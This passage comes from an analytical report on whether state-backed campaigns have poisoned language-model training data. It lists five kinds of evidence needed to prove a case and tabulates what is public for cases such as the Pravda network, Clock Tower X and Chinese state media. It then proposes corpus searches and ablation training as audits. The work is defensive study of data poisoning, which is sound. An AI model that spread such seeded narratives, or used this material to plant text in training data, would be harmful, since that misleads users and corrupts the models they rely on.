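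### What would prove a case

Slanted answers alone don't show that anyone planted text, and planted pages alone don't show that a model has changed. To prove that a state successfully seeded a model's training data, investigators would need to show five things:

1. The state, or someone working for it, meant to influence language models.
2. Identifiable pages came from that campaign.
3. Those pages, or copies of them, were in the training data of a particular model after filtering.
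4. The model's answers changed in the intended direction with live search off.
5. The change would not have happened without those pages.

The table shows how much of this evidence is public for the main cases.

| Case | Intent to influence models | Pages tied to the campaign | In a model's training data | Changed answers without search | Caused by those pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Inferred from behaviour | Yes, though the client is unknown | Only shown to be in Common Crawl | Not shown | Not shown |
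| Social Design Agency | Leaked plans, probably genuine | A few sites | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Clock Tower X | Yes, in a contract | Yes, the sites name their sponsor | Drop Site looked for evidence, but the route is unclear | Not clearly separated from search | Not shown |
| Hanover Institute | Very likely, but inferred | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| RT's biolabs article | No sign of it | Yes | Very likely, in Llama 3.1 | Only recitation shown | Not shown |
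| Chinese state-coordinated media | Probably not | Yes, for known articles | Very likely, in several commercial models | Yes, a gap between languages | Supported by an experiment on Llama 2 |

No case has all five. The campaigns with the best evidence of intent lack evidence of an effect on training, and the case with the best evidence of an effect was probably not an attempt to influence models. Evidence from one case can't replace what is missing in another. For example, the Llama experiment shows that Chinese state text can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show that Clock Tower X's text can, because Clock Tower X publishes a different kind of text in a language with far more competing text.

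Developers could supply much of the missing evidence. They could search their corpora for the domains in CheckFirst's dataset and the sites named in American filings, then publish how many documents survived filtering. If none did, the campaign's own pages could not have influenced that model through training, although copies on other sites might have. If many did, the developer could train two smaller models, one with those documents and one without, and compare their answers. The smaller models might not behave exactly like the commercial one, but they would provide the first direct evidence of how a real campaign's text affects a model when mixed with the rest of a corpus.
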